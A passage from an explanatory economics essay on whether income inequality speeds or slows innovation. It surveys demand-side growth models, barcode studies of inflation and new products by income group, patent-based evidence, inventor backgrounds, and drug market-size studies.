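The same two economists built this into a later model, which they set out in *Is Inequality Harmful for Innovation and Growth?* (2016). Anyone can make any good by a traditional method, which puts a ceiling on inventors' prices. People above a certain income can afford every innovative product and spend the rest of their money on traditional goods. The effect of a transfer then depends on where the two people stand relative to that threshold:

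- If both are below it, taking money from the poorer one and giving it to the richer one speeds up growth, because the richer one pays higher mark-ups.
- If the money goes from someone below the threshold to someone above it, growth slows, because the spending moves from inventions to traditional goods.
- If both are above it, nothing happens to growth.

Redistribution therefore raises growth most in this model when it gives money to people just below the threshold, whether the money comes from the rich or the poor. The threshold depends on how much better the new methods are than the old. If they are far better, almost everyone is below it and the 2006 result holds again. If they are only slightly better, the market-size effect dominates and equality is better for growth.

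*The Innovation Engel Curve* (Carvalho, Jaimovich and Rebelo, 2026) models an economy in which people eventually have as much as they want of each mass-market good. They then spend all their extra income on exclusive goods, which artisans make by hand. Firms invent new varieties only of mass-market goods. When income shifts to the top, mass-market firms may raise their mark-ups, since some of their customers care less about price. But they also sell less, and as long as mark-ups aren't too high, their profits fall. Greater demand for artisans also pushes up wages, which raises costs for other employers. As a result, fewer firms find it worthwhile to invent new varieties, and growth slows.

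The evidence comes from the bank and card transactions of 604,499 American households between 2015 and 2019, matched to the patents held by the firms that received the money. The top 1% of households by income spent their money at firms with fewer patents. Their spending was 35% less innovation-intensive than other people's when patents were weighted by how often later patents cite them, and 22% to 30% less when the measure used estimates of what the patents were worth.

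When Carvalho and colleagues fitted the model to the rise in the top 1%'s income share since the late 1970s, it accounted for 40% of the slowdown in US growth. Growth fell from 2.13% a year in the 1980s to 1.65% in the 2010s, so 40% of the slowdown is about 0.2 percentage points a year. The estimate depends on the assumption that exclusive goods involve no new varieties. Patents are also a poor measure of novelty in restaurants, fashion or private education, where rich people spend a lot. And a payment record identifies the shop but not necessarily the manufacturer, so a television from a large retailer would count towards the retailer's patents. The spending data support the idea that the very rich buy less patented technology per dollar, but they don't show that inequality caused the slowdown.

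Equality can also help when inventors improve existing products, as Zweimüller and Brunner (2005) found in *Innovation and Growth with Rich and Poor Consumers*. In the model, if a new version is 25% better than the old one, a buyer will pay up to a fifth of their income plus four-fifths of the old version's price. If the old version sells for $10, someone with an income of $100 will pay up to $28 for the new one, and someone with $110 will pay up to $30. A firm that wants to sell to everyone can charge only what the poor will pay, so making the poor richer raises its profit even on sales to the rich.

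When incomes are more unequal, the rich buy the best version of a product and the poor buy the second-best. Giving the poor more money then raises the price of the second-best version, which makes it a less attractive alternative for the rich and so partly protects the price of the best one. Zweimüller and Brunner found that a more equal distribution generally strengthens the incentive to innovate, though the effect is less simple than when one firm serves everyone.

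### Luxuries or the Model T

All of these models deal with how much firms invent. Foellmi and colleagues also modeled what kind of research firms do, in a 2014 journal article. Firms can create a new luxury, which is a product innovation, or find a way to make a cheaper, simpler version of an existing luxury, as Henry Ford did with the Model T in 1908. The second is mainly a process innovation, and it reduces cost more than quality.

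A firm that already sells a luxury product has a reason not to develop a cheap version, because some of its rich customers might switch. Suppose each of 20 rich people would pay $3,000 for a luxury car or $1,500 for a basic one, and each of 80 poor people would pay $500 for a basic one. A basic car costs $200 to make. If the firm sells it for $500, a rich customer could buy it and be $1,000 better off. To keep its rich customers, the firm must cut the price of the luxury car from $3,000 to $2,000. It loses $20,000 on them and makes $24,000 on the poor customers, for a gain of $4,000 before research costs.

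With a wider gap, the rich might pay $3,400 for a luxury car and $1,700 for a basic one, while the poor would pay only $450 for a basic one. The basic car would now cost the firm $25,000 in lost revenue from the rich and bring in only $20,000 from the poor, so the firm would not build it. A new luxury would be worth more to the firm than before. An outside firm could still make $20,000 from the basic car, since it has no luxury sales to protect. When Foellmi and colleagues allowed outsiders to compete in their model, the outsiders did all the process innovation.

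In the main version of the model, a wider income gap always reduces the share of goods that firms mass-produce. It also slows growth if innovations in mass production add more to the common stock of knowledge than new luxuries do, but speeds growth if new luxuries add more. In an earlier version from 2009, Foellmi and colleagues also considered the case where the two kinds of innovation make each other more productive. Growth is then fastest at some middle level of inequality.

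The result for mass production is weaker if inequality rises because more people become poor while the remaining rich become richer. Each poor person then has as much to spend as before, and there are more poor people to buy a basic car. Firms may do more mass production or less, depending on the other assumptions. The claim that inequality favours luxuries is therefore safest when inequality means a wider gap between two groups of fixed size.

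The history of consumer goods fits the sequence in the model well. About 1% of American households owned a car in 1908 and 50% in 1924. A General Electric refrigerator cost around $700 in 1922, when a Model T cost $450. About 1% of households had a refrigerator by 1925, and half did by 1938. Computers took about 20 years to go from 1% to 50% of households. Other countries had their own equivalents of the Model T, such as the Austin 7 in Britain in 1922 and the Citroën 2CV in France in 1949.

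This history is much weaker evidence on whether inequality affects how soon the cheap version arrives. The Nazi government backed the Volkswagen Beetle, so it was not simply a response to demand. Television spread very quickly in the United States after 1948, but Foellmi and colleagues attribute this to several causes, including advances in wartime technology and the end of a freeze on production. They also note that after the Second World War, Japan had less concentrated incomes than the United States and directed more of its research to processes. That is consistent with the model, but two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to provide much evidence.

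### Whether luxuries reach everyone else

If luxuries reliably turn into mass goods, it may not matter much that firms design them for the rich first. Hayek argued in the third chapter of *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that progress normally works this way. In an extract that The Freeman reprinted as *The Common Sense of Progress* (1960), he wrote that relatively poor people in America and western Europe could have cars, refrigerators or radios because richer people had once bought them as luxuries. He saw apparent extravagance as partly "payment for the experimentation with a style of living" that many people would later share.

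In a passage reprinted by FEE, an American free-market foundation, Hayek also made the stronger claim that many improvements would never have become available to everyone if they had not first been available to a few. He thought a planned society would face the same problem and would have to choose some people to try new things first. He had also argued in 1953 that progressive taxes discourage innovation by reducing what the rich will pay for new goods.

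Joseph Schumpeter's remark about silk stockings, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), often appears alongside Hayek's argument. Schumpeter observed that Queen Elizabeth I had silk stockings and that the achievement of capitalism was to bring them within reach of factory girls. But he emphasized cheap production, and thought that electric light did little for someone rich enough to buy plenty of candles and pay servants to look after them. He most admired innovations that ordinary people's spending made profitable, which is closer to the argument for the market-size effect than to Hayek's argument for rich pioneers.

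Kiminori Matsuyama worked out when goods spread from richer to poorer households in *The Rise of Mass Consumption Societies* (2002). In his model, producers get better at making a good the more of it they make. The first buyers' purchases therefore bring down the price until a second group can afford the good, and that group's purchases bring it down further. As the price falls, earlier buyers also have money left over for the next good they want.

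Suppose a good costs $25 to make at first, $12 once 20 households have bought it, and $6 once 50 have. It always sells at cost. Here are three ways to divide the same $1,400 of willingness to pay among 100 households:

| What households would pay | What happens |
|---|---|
| All 100 would pay $14 | Nobody buys at $25, so the price never falls |
| 20 would pay $30 and 80 would pay $10 | 20 buy, the price falls to $12, and it stops there |
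| 20 would pay $30, 30 would pay $15 and 50 would pay $7 | 20 buy, then 30 more at $12, then everyone else at $6 |

The top row is Hayek's case, in which nobody is rich enough to buy the early versions. In the middle row, the rich buy them, but the good never reaches anyone else because no group's income is close enough to that of the rich. Hayek was right that inequality can start the spread of a new good, but Matsuyama concluded that incomes should be neither too equal nor too unequal for that spread to continue.

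An industry can also start without rich buyers. In the top row, a firm could sell the first 20 units at $14, losing $220, and then make $60 on the next 30 and $400 on the last 50. That is a good investment if the firm can borrow the money and keep what it learns to itself. Matsuyama's model rules this out by assuming that each industry is competitive, so no firm can recover an early loss. Early adopters matter less where firms have patents or patient investors, or where a government places the first order. Hayek could answer that nobody knows in advance which products people will like, and that rich buyers find out with their own money. Investors also take that kind of risk, but they may take less of it if no customers will pay a high price early.

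Neither Hayek's argument nor Matsuyama's model applies to goods that rich people don't want, such as drugs for illnesses that only poor people get.

### What the models can settle

The models disagree about total innovation because they make different assumptions about what inventors can charge and where the rest of the money goes.

| Model | Assumption that matters most | Effect of more inequality on innovation or growth |
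|---|---|---|
| Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny | Older methods fix the price | Usually lower |
| Foellmi and Zweimüller, 2006 | The rich can buy only innovative goods | Higher |
| Foellmi and Zweimüller, 2016 | Older methods cap the price | Higher or lower |
| Zweimüller and Brunner | Inventors improve existing goods | Generally lower |
| Foellmi and colleagues | Firms choose between luxuries and mass production | Higher or lower |
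| Matsuyama | Practice makes production cheaper | Best at moderate inequality |
| Carvalho and colleagues | The rich turn to handmade goods | Lower |

Each of these assumptions probably describes some industries. A new cancer drug may have no close substitute, so its maker can charge rich patients a great deal, while a new kind of kitchen knife competes with all the old ones. An economy contains both kinds of product, and mathematics alone can't determine which matters more.

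Comparing growth rates across countries hasn't settled the question either. Foellmi and Zweimüller reviewed this research and found no clear pattern. Early studies suggested that inequality slows growth. Some later studies found that it speeds growth in rich countries and slows it in poor ones, while others found that inequality at the top of the distribution speeds growth and inequality at the bottom slows it. Even a consistent result would provide little evidence about demand for inventions, because inequality can also affect growth through saving, education and politics.

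The models agree more about which kinds of innovation inequality encourages than about how much it encourages overall. When a wider income gap leads firms to give up on poorer customers, the firms gain more from products the rich will pay extra for and less from making things cheaply. This holds whether total innovation rises or falls. For instance, more inequality reduced the reward for inventing when the older product was available at $20 and raised it when there was no older product, but in both cases the value of cutting the unit cost by $1 fell from $100 to $20.

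If the older product sold for $12, however, the inventor would earn more by still selling to everyone at $5 than by selling only to the rich, and cheaper production would be worth as much as before. The direction of research changes only if inequality is large enough, and competition weak enough, for firms to change which customers they serve. How often that happens depends on actual prices and incomes, which are inputs to the models.

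## Prices, new products and patents in consumer goods

Nielsen, a market-research company, has about 50,000 American households scan every barcoded product they buy, and records their income, age and education. Economists can use this data to see what rich and poor households buy, how the prices of those products change, and which products are new.

### Lower inflation for richer shoppers

Jaravel (2018), in *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations*, calculated separate inflation rates for income groups between 2004 and 2015. The top fifth had incomes above roughly $100,000, and the bottom fifth below roughly $20,000.

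| Average annual inflation | Bottom fifth | Top fifth | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop products on sale in consecutive years | 1.87% | 1.21% | 0.66 |
| Shop products, also counting new and discontinued ones | 0.54% | −0.35% | 0.88 |
| Everything households buy | 2.20% | 1.86% | 0.35 to 0.37 |

At the rates in the first row, a poor household's $100 basket from 2004 would cost about $123 by 2015, and a rich household's would cost about $114.

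The second row counts a new product as a gain, because people who switch to it presumably prefer it to what they bought before. To turn that gain into a price cut, Jaravel used a standard formula that multiplies the price index for existing products by

((1 − N) / (1 − E))^(1/(σ − 1))

N is the share of spending that goes to new products, and E is the share that used to go to products that have since disappeared. σ measures how readily buyers switch between similar products. If N is 10%, E is 2% and σ is 5.7 (the median estimate), the new products are worth as much as a 1.8% price cut. With the same N and E, the equivalent price cut would be 2.8% if σ were 4 and 0.8% if it were 11.5. New products took up nearly 10% of spending in the top fifth and about 8% in the bottom fifth, so richer households gained more for any value of σ. The gap in the second row ranges from 0.74 to 1.01 points across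 the values of σ that other economists have used.

The gap for all spending is smaller, partly because the data are coarser. To estimate it, Jaravel matched a household spending survey to official price series for 256 categories. A category such as "cheese" combines cheap and expensive cheese, and most of the gap comes from differences within categories like this. When he used the official categories for packaged goods alone, the gap was only about 0.27 points, less than half the gap in the barcode data. The true gap for all spending may therefore be larger than 0.37 points, but barcode data can't settle this because they don't cover spending such as rent and health care.

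These differences affect policy because the US government raises food stamp benefits in line with average food prices. In Equitable Growth's *Product innovations and inflation in the U.S. retail sector have magnified inequality*, Jaravel estimated that this rule implied a 24.8% increase in benefits between 2004 and 2015, while an index of the food that eligible households buy would have implied a 35.5% increase.

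### Whether growing demand causes new products

Jaravel argued that the gap arose because more households became rich, which raised demand for premium products and led firms to launch more of them. The new products competed with the existing ones and held their prices down. For example, sales of organic food grew by 11.2% a year, compared with 2.8% for all food. Organic spinach cost 60% more than ordinary spinach in 2004 but only 7% more in 2015.

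Across the whole dataset, the categories that grew fastest also had more new products and lower inflation. But the new products and lower inflation could have caused the growth, or the things rich people like may be easier to improve. To separate these explanations, Jaravel used population changes, which shifted demand for reasons unrelated to the products themselves.

Suppose people over 65 buy 70% of a certain tea and 20% of a certain energy drink. If the number of over-65s grows by 3% a year and the number of younger people stays the same, ageing alone should raise demand for the tea by 2.1% a year and for the energy drink by 0.6%. These predictions don't depend on how good either product is or on what happens to its price. If the tea then gets more new varieties and lower inflation than the energy drink, growing demand is the likely reason.

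Jaravel did this calculation with 7,326 groups of households, defined by age, education, race, state and whether they had children. He measured what each group bought in 2004–2006, held those shares fixed, and used only the changes in the groups' sizes to predict the growth in demand for 8,600 market segments, such as the most expensive tenth of ricotta. Economists call this a shift-share design.

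Each extra percentage point of annual demand growth lowered inflation for existing products by 0.42 points a year, or by 0.62 points with new products included. In the example, demand for the tea grows 1.5 points faster, so its annual inflation would be about 0.6 points lower.

One problem is that older people may be less willing to try new things, which would make firms launch fewer products for them however fast their numbers grew. Jaravel therefore repeated the analysis using only differences between groups of the same age, then did the same for education, race and the other characteristics. The lowest estimates were 0.27 for existing products and 0.53 when new ones were included, and all the estimates had the same sign. Separately, comparing only products of a similar kind and price level gave 0.23 and 0.38. The design also relies on manufacturers having foreseen the population changes,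 which is plausible for something as slow as ageing.

A second test compared the effects of market size and market growth on prices. Because many grocery brands are regional, Jaravel could compare states where a product started with many likely buyers to states where the number of likely buyers was rising. Prices rose more slowly where demand was growing, but a large market that wasn't growing had almost no effect on inflation. His explanation is that firms enter a growing market until competition has used up the extra profit, and then stop. The gains therefore go to whichever group's spending is rising fastest, and a rich group with a large but stable share of spending would get no special advantage. If market size mattered instead, the middle class would gain the most, since it accounts for most of the spending.

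Jaravel then estimated how much of the inflation gap this mechanism could explain. Changes in the number and income of households in each income band predicted a gap of 0.34 points, about half of the 0.66 he observed. With new products included, the predicted gap was 0.49 points and the observed gap was 0.88. These figures reflect economic growth as well as rising inequality. The income bands were fixed, so even if all incomes had grown at the same rate, more households would have crossed $100,000 into the top band, and demand would have shifted somewhat towards premium products.

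The lower prices came largely from thinner profit margins. Jaravel estimated that falling mark-ups explained between 58% and all of the effect of demand on the prices of existing products, under two different assumptions about how firms compete. Records from 250 stores of one grocery chain, including wholesale costs, also suggested that mark-ups accounted for more than half of the link between shoppers' incomes and inflation. So richer shoppers mostly benefited from more competition, and there is little sign that firms found cheaper ways to make things for them.

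Jaravel's study provides limited evidence about technology because its barcode data cover between 7% and 13% of household spending, mostly on food and household supplies. Jaravel acknowledged that these categories are not known for major technological advances. A new flavour of yogurt counts as a new product, just as a new kind of battery does. The study is good evidence that firms choose which products to sell according to whose spending is growing. Drug markets provide a better test of whether firms choose expensive, uncertain research in the same way.

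### From shopping to patents

In *Transforming Luxuries into Necessities*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure research more directly. Using the same household purchases, they identified the company behind each barcode and matched 44,030 companies to US patent records for 2004 to 2016. They then split the firms into two halves by the share of their sales that went to households with incomes of $100,000 or more.

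In a typical year, the half of firms that sold more to rich households filed four to six times as many patents per dollar of sales as the other half. The ratio ranged from 1.6 in 2007 to about 11 in 2011, which suggests that a few firms strongly affect the averages.

The ratio is also mismatched because it compares all of a firm's patents with only the sales that households scanned at home. The companies with the most patents in the sample are LG, Microsoft, General Electric and Apple, whose patents have little to do with groceries. If such firms sell mostly to richer households, they alone could account for much of the gap. Carvalho and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with the top 1% spending their money at firms with fewer patents, although they studied a smaller, richer group and a wider range of spending.

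Firms with better technology may attract rich customers, so even a reliable gap wouldn't show that rich customers cause more research. Du and colleagues therefore also looked at how patents changed with inequality. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all of it.

They built their measure of each firm's exposure to inequality in two stages:

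- They predicted each state's Gini in each year by taking its 2004 value and applying the average percentage change in all the other states. This removes changes that a firm's own success might have caused in its home state.
- They averaged these predictions for each firm, weighting each state by its share of the firm's sales in the year the firm first appears in the data.

Suppose one firm sells only in a state that started with a Gini of 0.48, another only in a state that started at 0.42, and inequality elsewhere rises by 5%. The first firm's exposure rises by 0.024 and the second's by 0.021. The test is whether the first firm's patenting falls relative to the second's.

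Du and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation rise in firms' exposure to income inequality went with 5.3% fewer patents, a modest drop. (A standard deviation is a typical difference from the average.) The drop was 8.7% among firms that relied more on poorer customers. Among firms that relied less on them, the effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study held average income constant, so the results concern how income is spread rather than its average level.

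Most of the difference between 5.3% and 8.7% arises because exposure varied more among firms with poorer customers. The effect per unit of exposure is almost the same, at 0.006 for all firms and 0.007 for those with poorer customers. With the same rise in exposure as the full sample, firms with poorer customers would have filed about 6.2% fewer patents. The percentages are also approximate, because many firms file no patents in a given year and the formula that handles the zeros doesn't convert exactly into percentages.

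The more serious problem is that the predicted percentage change is nearly the same for every state, so the test in effect compares firms that sold in states with high inequality in 2004 with firms that sold in states with low inequality. These states differ in many other ways, and anything else that slowed patenting among firms selling in the more unequal states could produce the same result. When Du and colleagues repeated the test on five narrower samples of firms, they got similar estimates, but each was significant only at the 10% level.

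Patents are also a poor measure of process innovation, because a firm that finds a cheaper way to fill shampoo bottles, for example, may keep the method secret. The models predict that inequality will weaken the incentive to make things more cheaply, but patent counts could miss much of any fall in this kind of innovation.

### More for the rich or less for the poor

In Jaravel's data, both rich and poor gained product variety, but the rich gained it faster. Counting new products lowered measured inflation for every income group, by roughly 1.3 percentage points a year for the bottom fifth and 1.6 points for the top fifth.

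Du and colleagues found nearly the reverse. Where inequality had more room to rise, firms with poorer customers patented less, while patenting by firms with richer customers showed no clear change. This supports the models' prediction that a wider income gap discourages invention for the poor, but not that it encourages invention for the rich.

Both findings could be true, because they concern different changes. Jaravel studied growth in demand, including growth from a population that is getting richer overall. Du and colleagues studied a wider spread of incomes around the same average. A growing number of rich households could bring more premium products onto the shelves, while inequality reduces research for everyone else. The evidence for the effect on premium products is much stronger, because Jaravel used thousands of separate population changes, while Du and colleagues relied mostly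 on where inequality was high to begin with.

### How far goods spread down the income scale

The same purchase records can be used to test the early-adopter argument that the poor eventually benefit from what the rich buy first. Du and colleagues followed each firm's products in a category, such as shampoo, from the first year the firm sold any. Over the next twelve years, the average price fell by about $0.80, or 21% of the mean price of $3.80. The average buyer's rank in the income distribution fell by about four percentiles, and low-income households' share of sales rose.

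The number of firms in a new category nearly doubled within five years, and sales became less concentrated in the largest firms. This fits Jaravel's finding that competition lowers prices.

These figures are less precise than they seem. A product's first sale means its first sale in the data, so a brand sold since 1960 counts as new in 2004. The regression also controls for each firm's products in a category and for each category in each year. Because a product's age is the current year minus the year it first appeared, these controls make it hard to distinguish a steady effect of age from other trends. A simpler calculation from category averages avoids this second problem and gives a similar price fall of 17%, after adjusting for general inflation.

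Even taken at face value, the spread is slow. If a product's average buyer started at the 60th percentile, the average buyer twelve years later would be at the 56th. By comparison, American car ownership went from 1% of households to half in 16 years. Jaravel concluded that this kind of spread is not a central feature of packaged goods, though it could be in cars or electronics. He gave scotch and tobacco as examples of the many packaged goods that have separate groups of customers for as long as they are sold. He also checked that early purchases by the rich weren't creating his results, by comparing whole categories instead of early and late buyers of the same product.

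Prices fell and poorer households bought more, which supports Hayek's account of the direction in which goods spread. But Hayek also claimed that the poor would often not have got the goods at all without rich pioneers. These data can't test that claim because they include no comparison with products that started in the mass market. The patent gap could arise because rich customers pay for early research, or simply because technology companies have rich customers.

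### A model with a very large gain from redistribution

Du and colleagues used these patterns to set the parameters of a model of the whole US economy. As in Foellmi and Zweimüller's 2006 model, people buy goods in order of priority. The main additions are that several firms compete within each product line and do research to cut their costs, and that people rich enough to own one of everything spend the rest of their income on a luxury service whose providers do no research.

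In this model, every new product eventually becomes a basic good, so long-run growth depends on how fast firms improve basic goods. When the poor have less money, those firms earn less from cutting costs, so they do less research. Basic goods then take more labour to produce, which leaves fewer people to invent new products. In the model, raising the Gini by 0.01 reduces annual growth by about 0.06 percentage points.

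The paper then simulates taxes and benefits that would lower the Gini from 0.484 to 0.376, roughly its level in the 1970s. In the simulation, annual growth rises from 1.64% to 2.21%, and 99.4% of households end up better off. The introduction puts the average welfare gain at about 70%, while the detailed results show that the households that gain would need 56.9% more income to be equally well off without the reform.

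The median household receives a transfer worth only about 21% of its income, so much of its gain must come from faster growth. An extra 0.57 percentage points of growth a year makes people about 32% richer after 50 years, and about 75% richer after 100, than they would otherwise be.

That extra growth depends more on the model's assumptions than on the evidence on inequality and patents. Du and colleagues set the model's numbers using figures such as national growth, research spending and the speed at which prices fell, not their own estimate of how inequality affects patenting. The 2006 model ranked goods in a similar way and predicted that inequality speeds up growth, so whether inequality speeds up or slows growth depends on the other assumptions.

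The reform also doesn't reduce work in the model, because everyone supplies the same amount of labour whatever the tax rate. In the model, the faster growth also lasts forever, and a pattern from groceries and household goods holds for the entire economy, including software and medicine. If higher taxes led people to work less, or if growth rose only for a decade or two, the gain would be much smaller. The model helps show how redistribution could speed up innovation, but 57% or 70% is not a realistic forecast of a tax reform's effect.

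### Inventors who resemble their customers

Products could also favour the rich because of who invents them. People tend to notice problems that they or their friends have. Josephine Cochrane patented a dishwashing machine in 1886 because she wanted to protect her fine china, a concern that a poor inventor would not have had.

Bell and colleagues (2019) found that American children with parents in the top 1% of earners were ten times as likely to become inventors as those with parents in the bottom half. They linked tax records, patents and school test scores for a sample of 1.2 million inventors, according to Fortune (2017). Children from many backgrounds did well in maths, but those from richer families were much more likely to become inventors. Raj Chetty, who led the research, said the gaps "don't seem to be about differences in ability to innovate".

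In *Social Push and the Direction of Innovation* (2023), Einiö, Feng and Jaravel examined whether these backgrounds affect what people make. Their clearest evidence concerns gender. Women accounted for 54% of the time people spent on phone apps from venture-backed startups, and that share was 9 percentage points higher when an app's founders were all women than when they were all men. Startups with female founders also sold a larger share of their packaged goods to households headed by women, even within narrow product categories.

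Koning and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in medicine, where patents with a woman as lead inventor were more likely to focus on women's health. That link has weakened over time, perhaps because public funders now support more research on women's health regardless of who does it. Einiö and colleagues found that, across all industries, the link between inventors' gender and their customers' gender was stable from 1984 to 2014, while women's share of inventors rose from 5% to 13%.

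The evidence on family income, which matters more here, is more limited. American entrepreneurs from the richest fifth of families worked in industries where the share of sales going to high-income households was about 4% higher than in those chosen by entrepreneurs from the poorest fifth, but these data cover only 275 entrepreneurs. In Finland, where tax records cover everyone, the link for entrepreneurs was stronger, but excluding farming removed more than nine-tenths of it.

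These comparisons are between whole industries, such as food and finance. Einiö and colleagues estimate the full American effect at about 24%, but they assume that family income matters within industries to the same relative extent as gender does.

People from rich families may also choose certain industries because they have the right contacts or qualifications, regardless of what they know about customers. To test whether social experience itself matters, an early version of the study used Finnish military service. The army assigns conscripts to dormitories alphabetically within each squadron, according to Einiö's *Working Papers* page, so their roommates are close to random. Entrepreneurs who had lived with people from lower-income families were more likely to create necessity products, according to the abstract in the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Innovation &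 Entrepreneurship Seminar* (2022).

The 2023 draft used fellow students instead. It covered 51,186 Finns who later became entrepreneurs and compared those who had entered the same programme at the same school in different years. The mix of students varies from year to year largely by chance, and a check confirmed that it didn't predict the students' own backgrounds.

Entrepreneurs whose fellow students came from poorer families tended to start businesses in industries that sell more to poorer people. The effect appeared only among entrepreneurs from richer families, perhaps because everyone already knows something about how the rich live. The mix of family incomes among fellow students had no measurable effect on what the entrepreneurs later earned, which suggests they weren't simply responding to better business opportunities.

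Entrepreneurs whose fellow students came from richer families chose industries with higher income elasticities, but the effect was very small. An industry's income elasticity is the percentage change in spending on its products that follows a 1% change in income, and it is higher for luxuries than for necessities. When the average family income of fellow students rose by one standard deviation (about €12,300), the elasticity of the industry an entrepreneur chose rose by 0.01, from an average of about 1.12. Most of these entrepreneurs ran ordinary businesses, so the test concerns which trade people enter more than what they invent.

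The student test now appears in a separate paper, *Social Exposure, Innovator-Consumer Homophily, and Inequality* (Einiö, Feng and Jaravel, 2025), which estimates that differences in fellow students explain around a quarter of the gender match between inventors and customers. The rest would come from other causes, such as family, friends and personal experience.

In the 2023 draft's model of the economy, inventors' tendency to serve people like themselves widened differences in living costs between income groups more than market size did. That ranking deserves little weight because it depends on the estimate of about 24%, most of which is assumed.

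The effects of having more customers and more inventors are hard to separate in the barcode data. A growing group may supply both, so some of the new products that Jaravel attributed to growing demand could have come from a growing number of inventors who understood what the group wanted. This probably explains only a small part of his result, since most of the products came from established manufacturers and the period was short, but his method can't rule it out.

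Giving poor people more money should bring them more new products if firms follow buyers' money, but letting children from poor families become inventors would help more if inventors mostly serve people like themselves. The IMF's *Innovation's Unseen Frontier* (2025) cites a model in which giving the most able 1% of people equal opportunities, regardless of family background, could raise the growth rate by 55%.

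More equal incomes might not be enough to give children from poorer families the same chance of becoming inventors. Finland has low income inequality and high social mobility, but children from richer families there are still much more likely to become inventors. In *Parental Education and Invention*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues studied 1.45 million Finns and found that the link between parents' income and whether their children became inventors was much weaker after accounting for parents' education. They also used distance to the nearest university to isolate the effect of parents' education, and found that having a parent with a master's degree made a child considerably more likely to invent.

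## Natural experiments in medicine

Drugs are the best-studied case of firms directing research to where buyers have money to spend. Each illness is a separate market, because a migraine pill doesn't treat gout. Medical journals have required firms to register their trials since 2005, and regulators list every drug they approve, so economists can measure how much research goes into each illness. Governments sometimes change who pays for drugs, which changes the revenue from treating an illness without changing how many people have it or how well scientists understand it.

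Most of the changes that economists have studied took place in the United States, which accounts for about 40% of the world drug market.

### Ageing populations

In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Acemoglu and Linn used population changes to predict demand for drugs, as Jaravel later did for groceries. They measured how much each of five age groups spent on 34 categories of drugs in the late 1990s, then predicted the size of each category's market from changes in the groups' size and income between 1970 and 2000. For example, as the baby boomers left their twenties, the predicted market grew for drugs that people in their thirties and forties use.

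When the predicted market for a drug category grew by 1%, the number of new drugs in it grew by about 5%, excluding generics (copies of drugs whose patents have expired). With generics included, the increase was 7% to 10%, or 4% to 6% in the 2003 version of the study. The new drugs tended to arrive about five years before the market grew, which makes sense because firms can predict population ageing.

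Acemoglu and Linn based their main measure of the market on each age group's total income, but they got similar results with other measures. Total income and the number of patients mostly grew together, so the study can't show which one firms were responding to.

An elasticity of 5 is surprisingly large. In Acemoglu and Linn's basic model it would be about 1, because twice the revenue pays for twice the research.

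Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2011), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found a much weaker response. They used sales in 14 countries between 1997 and 2007 to estimate what a drug earns over its lifetime, and counted only drugs with a new active ingredient. Because a good new drug can itself increase revenue, they used only the differences in revenue that could be predicted from population and deaths from disease. Their preferred elasticity was 0.25, or 0.23 in the version published in 2015, according to the abstract on the blog Healthcare Economist. With an elasticity of 0.23, a market 10% larger would attract about 2% more new drugs, compared with about 60% more at an elasticity of 5.

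An elasticity of 0.23 also means that one additional drug requires 1/0.23, or about 4.3, times the revenue of an average drug. In the 2015 version, this comes to $2.5 billion, which is plausible. Accounting studies at the time put the cost of developing a drug at $800 million to $1 billion, and making and distributing it takes up about half the revenue, so a firm would need $1.6 billion to $2 billion to break even.

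Dubois and colleagues' model shows why research might grow more slowly than the market. If N similar drugs share a market, each gets 1/N of the patients, and competition also pushes prices down in proportion to 1/N. Revenue per drug is then proportional to the number of patients divided by N², so a market needs four times as many patients to support twice as many drugs, an elasticity of 0.5. The lower estimate of 0.23 would make sense if new drugs were also getting harder to find or to get approved.

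Dubois and colleagues gave several reasons why their estimate was so much lower than Acemoglu and Linn's, but some explain little of the difference. They pointed out that Acemoglu and Linn counted generics and used only US revenue, yet Acemoglu and Linn still estimated about 5 without generics and got similar results when they measured market size across rich countries. Dubois and colleagues also objected that new drugs may have created some of the revenue, but Acemoglu and Linn had largely dealt with this by holding each age group's spending fixed.

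The definition of a new drug probably matters more. Acemoglu and Linn included new forms of existing drugs, such as slow-release pills, which are usually much cheaper to develop. Only about a third of the drugs the United States approves each year are new compounds. The studies also cover different periods, and useful drugs may have been easier to find in the 1970s. Most of the other estimates Dubois and colleagues reviewed were between 0.5 and 1.3, so the estimate of 5 looks like the outlier.

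Neither estimate is very informative about illnesses that attract almost no research. Dubois and colleagues' data leave out a class of drugs in any period when it had no new products, because there is no revenue to measure. Across the remaining four-year periods, an average of about 12 new drugs for cancer and the immune system appeared per period, worth $6.2 billion over their lifetimes. The class that includes drugs against parasites, which mostly affect people in poor countries, averaged 1.5 new drugs worth $9 million.

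### When someone else starts to pay

A change in insurance can raise the revenue from treating an illness even if the number of people at risk stays the same. Amy Finkelstein (2004) studied three US policies that made certain vaccines more profitable. As Acemoglu and Linn describe them, a 1986 policy created a fund to protect the makers of some childhood vaccines from lawsuits, health officials recommended in 1991 that all infants get the hepatitis B vaccine, and Medicare, the public health insurance for Americans aged 65 and over, decided in 1993 to pay for flu vaccination. Firms then started significantly more trials of new vaccines against those diseases.

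A much larger change came with Medicare Part D, which Congress passed in 2003 and which took effect in 2006. Before then, Medicare paid for drugs that patients received in a hospital or a doctor's office, but not for the pills they took home. Under Part D, private insurers sell drug coverage and the government subsidises it, especially for people with low incomes. Margaret Blume-Kohout and Neeraj Sood (2013) found that drug firms responded by doing more research on conditions common among older people.

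Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021), in *Market Size and Research*, confirmed this for 129 groups of diseases. A one-standard-deviation increase in Medicare patients' share of a disease's market was associated with 20.2% more drug development. For example, the number of drug candidates for Alzheimer's disease rose from about 20 to 60, with no comparable rise for inflammatory skin diseases, which few Medicare patients have.

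Byrski and colleagues followed scientific publications for ten years and found a 6.9% increase, too small to distinguish from chance. Company scientists published more, mostly on work connected to trials and products, but university scientists did not. Finkelstein had suggested that this kind of pattern occurs because firms already have many workable products "on the shelf" and start trials when expected revenue rises. Money for treatments can get these products tested, but there is little sign that it produces the discoveries behind them.

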